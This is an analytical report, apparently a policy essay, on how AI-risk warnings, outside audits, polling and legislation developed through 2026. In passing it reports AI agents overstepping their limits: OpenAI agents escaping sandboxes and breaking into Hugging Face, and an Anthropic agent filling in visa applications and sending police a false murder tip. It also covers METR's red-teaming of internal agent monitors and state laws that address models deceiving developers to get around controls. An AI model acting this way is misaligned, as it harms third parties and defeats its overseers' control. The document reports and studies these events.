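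To win, the plaintiffs have to prove there was an agreement, and several executives' public praise for an essay is fairly weak evidence of one. But a suit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. The Lawfare contributor had argued in March that uncertainty about competition law was already making AI firms reluctant to work together on safety. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some kinds of safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to the Associated Press.

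Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept the firms' right to ask Congress, the White House or a government agency to regulate AI. This gives firms that want to slow down together a legal reason to say so in public.

### Who checks, and who pays

Every penalty considered so far depends on somebody finding out what a firm did. A court needs evidence of the harm, an insurer needs to know how careful the firm is, and when two rivals agree to test, each needs to know that the other isn't cheating. A third-party audit, in which a body outside the firm's control examines its safety claims, could supply this information.

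Such an audit usually begins with an agreement about what the auditors may see and for how long. They then read records, question staff and run their own tests. The firm checks their draft for trade secrets and security problems, and then the auditors either publish the report or hand it over privately. A thorough auditor later checks whether the firm has fixed the problems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the July breach, shows how much an outside investigation depends on its terms. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved insufficient. They state that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Without that statement, readers could not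 tell whether the firm had edited out bad news. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the following week, when OpenAI had still not noticed that the intruders were its own agents.

METR also reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, on more generous terms than before, and reported in October 2026 that the system had gaps. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week pilot in which two outside researchers had deep access to the firm's systems and staff and gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report. The public got a shorter account. OpenAI has since said it fixed the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it uses, but METR has not checked this, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

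OpenAI has also widened its monitoring. A week after the review, it said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Some of these changes were under way before the review ended, so they can't all be credited to METR. Anthropic had allowed a similar three-week exercise earlier in the year, in which METR (2026) found several weaknesses. Anthropic then fixed some of them, and none seriously undermined the main claims in its own risk report.

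The traditional weak point of auditing is that companies pay the accountants who audit their books, so an accountant who is too strict may lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a field experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Some plants were instead assigned auditors at random, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

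AI firms could do the same by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose the auditor. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on firms for access, and a firm that disliked a report could decline to invite it again. There are also few qualified reviewers. David Rein of METR, for example, took part in the reviews of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

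An auditor is independent to the extent that the firm cannot choose, pay or dismiss it, decide what it sees, or stop it from publishing. None of METR's reviews met all these conditions, because each took place at the firm's invitation. Six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. Those auditors may not be fully independent either if the companies both choose and pay them.

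### What firms did after July without a law

The best evidence for Huang's optimism is what happened after the Hugging Face breach. No statute required AI firms to tighten their safeguards, but they did. SE Gyges takes this as proof that one frightening example was enough, and OpenAI's conduct that autumn partly supports the claim:

- On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months.
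- On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as something to work towards.
- In October it extended its monitoring.
- In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards at each stage from research to release.

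OpenAI also stopped work at its own expense. On 26 September Fortune reported that the firm's agents had escaped from a sandbox again the previous weekend, and that the firm was pausing training for the second time. The new escape counts against Gyges's view that the problem was more or less under control after July. But the pause is good evidence against the simplest version of the game, in which a firm never gives up ground to its rivals unless forced to.

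It is less clear that the firms did all this without public pressure. Kahn points out that the Trump administration called its early requests to the firms voluntary but strongly implied that it might restrict the products of any firm that refused. He also cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had privately planned for the political and public backlash that would follow a major AI disaster. Firms that expect a backlash already face the kind of penalty the game requires, and that penalty depends on the public hearing what went wrong.

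The public had not heard about the early signs of trouble at OpenAI in May and early July. The company made repairs and resumed its evaluations, and it introduced broader changes only after Hugging Face announced the intrusion and reporters took up the story. Anthropic also had incidents unknown to the public, some of which it discovered only in the autumn, when it searched back through its logs. One of its agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn reports that the authorities learned of this months later.

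The comparison is imperfect, because the July breach was more serious than what OpenAI's staff had seen in May, and a firm might have reacted more strongly to it even without public attention. But the retreat from the pause pledges fits the same pattern. Four leading firms had weakened those pledges by early June, when few people outside the industry were paying attention. The new safeguards came after July, when public attention was much greater.

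## What warnings do to public beliefs and behaviour

Public attention probably helped make AI firms more careful after July 2026, but most people who hear a warning about AI have no influence over how a firm runs its laboratory. Huang thought that alarm left these people worse off. His opponents expected warnings to inform them and win their support for safety rules. Researchers can test parts of both claims by showing a warning to a randomly chosen group and comparing their answers with those of people who did not see it. Polls measure what people think in their ordinary lives, but so much happens between polls that it is hard to say what changed anyone's mind.

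### Worrying about two things at once

In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) makes the familiar complaint that people who blindly believe talk of extinction will miss real risks, such as economic upheaval.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their predictions before collecting any data. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms such as biased decisions, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were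 or how serious they would be.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. The only hint that they distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with 4,800 new participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which chance could easily explain. The earlier result deserves little weight because it was not repeated and because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses, of which three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

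This is good evidence that a person can worry about extinction and biased software at the same time. It is weaker evidence that newspapers and governments can attend to both, because they have limited space and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the effect of these narratives on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. Bode's complaint was mostly about the press, so the experiments do not refute it.

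### What changes people's minds

The quarter-point change was small, but people had seen only five headlines. At the Harvard event, 89 people answered a survey before and after a talk and discussion about the risk. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. These people had chosen to attend, nobody surveyed a comparison group, and the change may not have lasted.

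The people at Harvard who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a similar result among AI experts, whose opinions barely moved after they read some material on AI safety. This pattern somewhat supports Huang's more moderate claim that warnings were once useful but now add little. But the pattern applies only to people who have heard the arguments, and many have not.

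The tone of a warning also matters. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. One group read a frightening article about catastrophic risks from AI, another read a hopeful article about efforts to reduce them, a third read a mixture, and a control group read no article.

The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9 percent called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group. But people also found this article less credible. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one raised it at least as much as the frightening one, partly because its readers came away thinking regulation would work. The frightening article did the most to increase support for a six-month pause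 in some AI development.

Johanna urges caution about these results because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Still, it is plausible that people will support an ordinary measure if it sounds effective, but need to be frightened before they support a drastic one.

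*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested several messages on 1,063 people to find out which would mobilise people to demand regulation. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent public warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered cases of suicide linked to chatbots.

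Trippenbach and colleagues think people tend to dismiss dangers that resemble nothing in their experience. The 1983 film *The Day After* is an apparent counterexample, since it showed a nuclear war and affected public opinion. They reply that viewers already knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If that is right, a forecast becomes much more persuasive once people can connect it to a real event.

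In late July 2026 the research firm Engagious played a script in favour of AI safety rules to groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For a second round in August, the firm replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face breach. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the new version was much more persuasive and horrified many of the participants.

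The comparison is suggestive, but it was not a controlled experiment. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an argument that AI makes people dumber, and gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. Still, its result agrees with the online searches and with common sense, because the agents actually broke into Hugging Face, while an executive's fear is an opinion about the future. A warning that discloses an incident may therefore make a catastrophe more believable than another forecast would.

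The participants also supported all six policies that Engagious described, including incident reporting and a way to switch off AI in a crisis, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found similarly broad support in seven countries, using a conjoint experiment, in which people judge policies whose features the researchers vary at random. This method shows how much each feature matters to people, even if they would not name it as a reason. Participants strongly favoured regulating AI, and generally preferred safety to innovation and public oversight to self-regulation. People who want moderate rules may therefore be able to win support without persuading anyone that AI could end humanity.

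### Fear and something to do about it

Health campaigners have argued for decades about whether frightening people helps. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours the technique, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers it ineffective.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, an average person who received such a message would score higher than about 61 percent of those who did not. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger, and when they asked for a single action instead of a lasting change of habit. Tannenbaum and colleagues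 found no circumstances in which the messages backfired, which counts against the general claim that frightening people does harm.

*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* sets out one theory of why advice helps. It holds that people first judge how serious a threat is and then whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. For example, a family with a storm cellar will go down to it when the sirens sound, but a family with nowhere to go may tell itself that the forecasters are usually wrong.

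Researchers have much less evidence about behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, most of them from 2020 to 2024. Frightening messages generally improved attitudes to vaccination and made people more likely to say they would get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that frightening material made no difference to how many had a tetanus vaccination. One study can't settle the matter, but it is a reason to be careful with the AI experiments, all of which measured only what people said.

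Warnings about AI differ greatly in how much people can do in response. Hugging Face's users could replace their access tokens at once, but an individual can do almost nothing about Hinton's estimate. On this theory, many people would avoid thinking about his estimate.

A poll from just before the breach fits this prediction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction likely and still ranked other issues higher. Perhaps they felt helpless, but some may have said "likely" only because agreeing with a pollster is easy, in which case the poll exaggerates how many people believe in the danger.

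### False alarms

Huang said people who predict disaster have a "horrible" record. If the public stops listening after repeated failed predictions, each new forecast makes it harder to warn people about a real danger. Tornado researchers have studied this problem more closely than anyone in AI, because the US weather service issues many warnings and can check each one within hours. Over one five-year period, 74 percent of its tornado warnings were false alarms.

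Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They estimated how deaths and injuries varied with the share of recent warnings in the area that had been false, allowing for other differences between the storms. When that share was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much areas typically differ), they expected 12 to 29 percent more deaths. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had dulled people's responses, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

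Other researchers dispute the effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents had a poor idea of that share and generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. People who believed there were more false alarms were more likely to take shelter.

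Deaths are better evidence of behaviour than survey answers, because people may misremember what they did or flatter themselves. But Simmons and Sutter could not observe what anyone did when the sirens sounded, and areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons they did not account for. A cry-wolf effect seems likely, but it may not be large in every case.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't necessarily mean forecasters should warn less. Simmons and Sutter found that a false alarm adds about as many casualties as a longer warning prevents, so the weather service could not save lives just by issuing more or fewer warnings. Over the period, better measurement reduced false alarms without a matching increase in missed storms, and Simmons and Sutter estimate that the fall in false alarms reduced deaths by 4 to 11 percent. Better tests of AI models could improve warnings about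 AI in the same way, and in that respect engineering makes warnings more useful.

In 2016 Hinton confidently predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He said hospitals should therefore stop training radiologists. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and decide what an image means for treatment. Hospitals that followed his advice would now be short of radiologists. His forecast is a good example of the harm Huang feared, although, like most of the failed predictions Huang listed, it was about jobs.

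OpenAI may have made a different sort of mistake with GPT-2. In February 2019 it announced the language model but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The precaution lasted only nine months, and OpenAI presented it as a response to uncertainty. The firm could hardly have waited for proof of misuse before deciding whether to be careful. Many people still remember the decision as a false alarm, and GPT-2 does look harmless beside the models of 2026.

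A run of false alarms is also weaker evidence against a forecaster than it seems. Suppose somebody warns of ten independent dangers and correctly gives each a 10 percent chance. On average, nine of the ten won't happen. There is a 35 percent chance that none will, and anyone who forgets the percentages will then think the forecaster was wrong every time. This doesn't excuse people who say that something will happen and are wrong.

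### Polls before and after the summer of 2026

If warnings strongly affect public opinion, some sign of it should appear in polls taken after Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September, and 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

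That is almost the same as seven months earlier, in February, when 63 percent gave a similar answer in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In mid-May, 71 percent did so in a YouGov poll (2026). The three polls worded their questions differently, and Pew also let people answer "not sure", as 16 percent did, so small differences mean little. But if the warnings had persuaded a large part of the public that AI was moving too fast, the September figure would probably be well above the others.

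The gap between Democrats and Republicans may have grown more than the overall share of people who say AI is advancing too quickly. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said it was. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 percent. The gap grew from 5 points to 22, although differences in the polls' wording could account for some of this.

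Comparisons over time are better when a question keeps the same wording. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026 to a question about how concerned people are that AI could end the human race, and the results point to a similar division. The annual survey in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) uses more general questions.

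| Answer | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup, all adults) | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup, ages 18 to 29) | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, liberals) | 42% | not compared | 61% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, conservatives) | 45% | not compared | 44% |

Liberals became much more worried about extinction, while conservatives hardly changed. This matches the reactions Engagious observed to the executives' warnings. The difference may also reflect what people heard from politicians they trust, since they heard warnings and reassurances together and many probably listened to their own side. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump opposed slowing down because of competition with China.

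Worry did not increase steadily between 2023 and 2026 either. In April 2023, 46 percent of American adults in a YouGov poll were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The next month, leading AI scientists and executives signed a widely reported statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The figure was 43 percent by November (YouGov, 2023) and had fallen to 36 percent by the end of 2024 (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*), so the statement did not cause lasting public alarm. Concern rose again during 2025 (YouGov, 2025), well before the Hugging Face breach.

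Nobody can credit the warnings alone with the changes in 2026. Other possible causes in the same months were the breach itself, more capable models, worries about work and an election campaign in which data centres became an issue. Public anxiety also leads executives and journalists to talk more about a danger. Gallup's annual survey cannot separate these causes because they all occurred within the same year. Some of the souring of opinion came before the summer. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that more Americans expected AI to do harm in their daily lives.

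The level of fear that polls find also depends heavily on the question. In late September, 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but only 27 percent of the voters in Jain's poll thought extinction likely. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which most people rejected extremely negative statements about AI. People can be concerned about something without expecting it, so quoting only the 73 percent makes the public sound more frightened than it is.

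Even the more worried answers look moderate rather than panicked, although the public had just heard an AI researcher say everyone might be dead by 2030. Quinnipiac found that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humanity, and that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

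### Students, neighbours and investors

According to Scribner, Huang worries that fear about their job prospects could put young people off college. Gallup's figures partly support this worry. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62 percent in 2025 to 75 percent in 2026, and the share who expect it to create jobs fell from 14 percent to 5 percent.

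It is much less clear that such fears keep anyone out of college. Someone who expects fewer jobs may decide that a degree is a waste of money, or may want one more in order to compete for the jobs that remain. College enrolment often rises during ordinary recessions, when work is scarce. A fall in enrolment would not prove Huang right, because tuition and the number of young people also affect enrolment. He needs evidence that students who hear the warnings make different choices from similar students who don't.

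His example also concerns warnings about jobs, which are separate from warnings about losing control of AI. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) mixes the two as well. It quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, complaining in March that AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", but most of the remarks it lists were about work and social disruption. An executive could stop predicting mass unemployment and still report that an agent had escaped from its sandbox.

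Huang also blames alarm about AI for weakening local support for the industry. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area and only 21 percent were in favour, but their reasons may have little to do with fear of an AI catastrophe. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 percent would support a local data centre, but this fell to 23 percent if it added $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12 percent if it added $50. More people named electricity costs or blackouts as their main concern than named job losses. The industry could probably win back more local support by paying for its own power than by persuading Amodei to stop publishing warnings.

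Huang's claim that alarm discourages people from using AI has better support. In a preregistered experiment, researchers showed 2,000 American and British managers one of three short videos. Managers who watched a summary of evidence that AI could displace workers were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less inclined to adopt or recommend AI than those who watched an unrelated video. This effect is larger than the average in Tannenbaum's review. The third video, about AI's productivity benefits, made no significant difference on average.

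Again, the video was about jobs, and the researchers measured only what the managers intended to do. Use of AI grew quickly in 2025, while concern about extinction was rising. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14 percent in April 2025 to 21 percent in November, and the share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 percent. The warnings may have slowed adoption, but they did not stop it.

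In January 2026, Huang complained that alarm was scaring investors away from AI safety. Later that month Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI, and in February Anthropic raised $30 billion, according to Axios. Investors may have been interested in Anthropic's products and ignored the essay, and only part of the money will go to safety. But Anthropic is the firm best known for its warnings, and it had no obvious trouble finding investors, so Huang's fear does not seem to have come true in its case.

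### Belief without much understanding

A person can become more worried about AI without learning anything about it. Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64 percent in 2024. The poll measured how confident people were in their knowledge, and people are often wrong about what they know, like the residents who misjudged their local tornado warnings.

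People who say they know more about AI are also more worried about it. In the YouGov poll of late 2024, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it might end the human race, compared with 36 percent of all respondents. Knowing more about AI may make people worry, or worry may lead them to read about it. Either way, the poll gives little support to the claim that only people who know little about AI are afraid of it.

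Another poll suggests that many people have no settled idea of how the danger would arise. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,770 adults. A majority thought AI would destroy humanity, and 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Those shares add up to more than 110 percent, so at least a tenth of respondents must have given both answers. The two answers can be consistent, because people could use a fairly limited AI to make a terrible weapon. But that is a different danger from the one Hinton and Amodei mostly warn about, and it calls for different precautions.

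Huang said in July 2026 that the public had already got the message about how powerful AI is. But when Engagious held its second round of focus groups, three or four weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, most participants had never heard of the breach, despite having absorbed years of general alarm about AI. Once someone described it to them, it did more than anything else to make the danger seem real.

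## What warnings have done to policy

A warning can change policy without changing public opinion, because it only has to reach the few hundred people who write laws and run agencies. But it is hard to show that a warning caused a policy change, because in 2026 those same people also saw agents break into computers, heard from lobbyists on both sides and fought an election.

### Telling the causes apart

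Dates are the easiest evidence to check when judging whether a warning led to a policy. A warning can't have caused a measure that officials had already drafted. Officials' stated reasons are also useful, although a politician may cite a warning because it suits a bill he already wanted. The content of a measure can help too. If a letter asks for something unusual and a bill provides it a month later, coincidence is unlikely. Anyone who looks only at warnings that came before a law will overrate their influence, so warnings that failed have to count as well.

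The effects of warnings are hard to separate from those of incidents. The Medicare breach led Australia to plan tougher AI rules, but only after the government learned of it three months later. Whether an incident rather than a warning produced a policy therefore depends partly on how policymakers learned of the incident.

### The extinction statement and the safety institutes

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. None of the leading laboratories did. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. The statement contained no specific request, so it was easy to sign, and its effects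 are hard to trace.

Eight days later Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that his country would host a summit on AI safety. The timing suggests that the statement may have influenced him, but he had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis the week before it, and his government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on AI models in April. ChatGPT, released six months before the statement, had already made the subject urgent.

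Sunak's speech on 26 October is better evidence. He quoted the statement in full and announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute. He argued that only the firms that made these models were testing them, and that the country should not rely on firms "marking their own homework". In June he had also chosen Ian Hogarth, an investor, to run the taskforce that became the institute. Hogarth had published a warning in the Financial Times that April, an essay calling for the race to "God-like AI" to slow down.

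At the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that AI might cause catastrophic harm. The United States announced its own institute that week, and Japan, Singapore and several others followed. Britain's institute became AISI, which built the Zero Energy test. A warning about extinction therefore helped create one of the main sources of independent test results on frontier models.

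The statement's influence in Washington is less clear. President Biden had summoned the heads of leading AI firms on 4 May, before it came out. In July seven firms promised to test their systems before release. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* said independent experts would do part of the testing. Eight more firms, including Nvidia, joined in September. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises "an important bridge to government action", and on 30 October Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had also become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

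President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. Both governments later dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But the institutes kept testing models. An organisation with staff and equipment seems to survive a change of government better than an order does.

### California and New York

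California is the clearest case of a warning that failed and then partly succeeded. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors every year. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of AI firms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

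Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it targeted models based on their size and cost, when a small model used in a hospital or power grid might be more dangerous. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which suggests he had the industry's interests in mind. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts to propose something better.

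In their June 2025 report, the experts recommended more openness, outside assessment and a system for reporting incidents. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Neither law requires the outside audits that SB 1047 would have imposed.

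No disaster happened between the veto and SB 53 to explain Newsom's change of position. SB 53 required less than the vetoed bill, and the experts' report addressed some of his objections. The warnings kept the issue under discussion, and the industry's resistance probably determined how much the law required.

FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these state laws with a federal draft and reveals a weakness in their reporting rules. The state laws count most kinds of critical safety incident only if somebody suffers actual harm, such as death or injury. They make an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. An agent that escaped without hurting anyone might therefore go unreported, although regulators would want to learn from such near misses.

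### Washington before and after the summer

Federal policy had begun to change before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In early June 2026, Trump issued an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted a bill to regulate frontier AI. A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers.

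That draft became the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) is dated 21 July in its file name, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach. The employees' letter came out a week later. Neither the letter nor Coxon's resignation can explain why the bill exists, and the breach can hardly explain it either. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Obernolte justified the bill more generally, saying that AI was advancing rapidly and the rules had to keep pace. Earlier warnings may have helped persuade him, but he did not mention any.

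One bill clearly came from the employees' letter. In August, Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, and Whitesides' office wrote in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that it "responds directly" to *Pacing the Frontier*. The bill would have CAISI test how well models can do AI research by themselves, and let the agency ask firms how much of that work no human reviews. Its timing, stated reason and subject all match the letter. But the sponsors also cited the July breach, and the bill provides much less than the employees requested, because it would measure how fast AI is advancing without developing any way to slow it down.

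*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a burst of activity by both parties, prompted by the warnings from Coxon and others in September. Within a week, two House members had founded a caucus, and another had promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their year-old bill for a federal programme to evaluate AI. In their letter they wrote that hacking by swarms of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. So the forecasts got legislators' attention, but the two senators cited incidents to persuade their colleagues.

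The employees did not get the vote they had requested. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should not smother innovation, and signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the election. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September but none had reached the House floor. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". He also rejected the international part of the employees' request, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026).

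### The White House Accord

On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" post, Trump signed a safety agreement with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a firm that trains or deploys frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

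1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". At first it had no deadlines. In December the firms agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the 31st, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

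Trump plainly had not come to accept the forecasts, so he must have signed for another reason. One possible reason is the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, which Mascellino connects to the accord's instruction that firms make sure their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave public confidence as a reason, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The administration also had a motive to prefer a voluntary pact to a law. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, notes that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

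All this suggests that disclosures did more than forecasts to bring about the accord. Private warnings had done very little. Basu mentions a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### The midterms and the December bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by wide margins. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that campaign groups concerned with AI had spent $72.3 million, about three-fifths of it from groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, and quotes the campaign group Public First calling this "a crushing blow" to the industry's fight against regulation.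 But Republicans lost almost everywhere, so many of these candidates would have lost even without the AI industry's backing.

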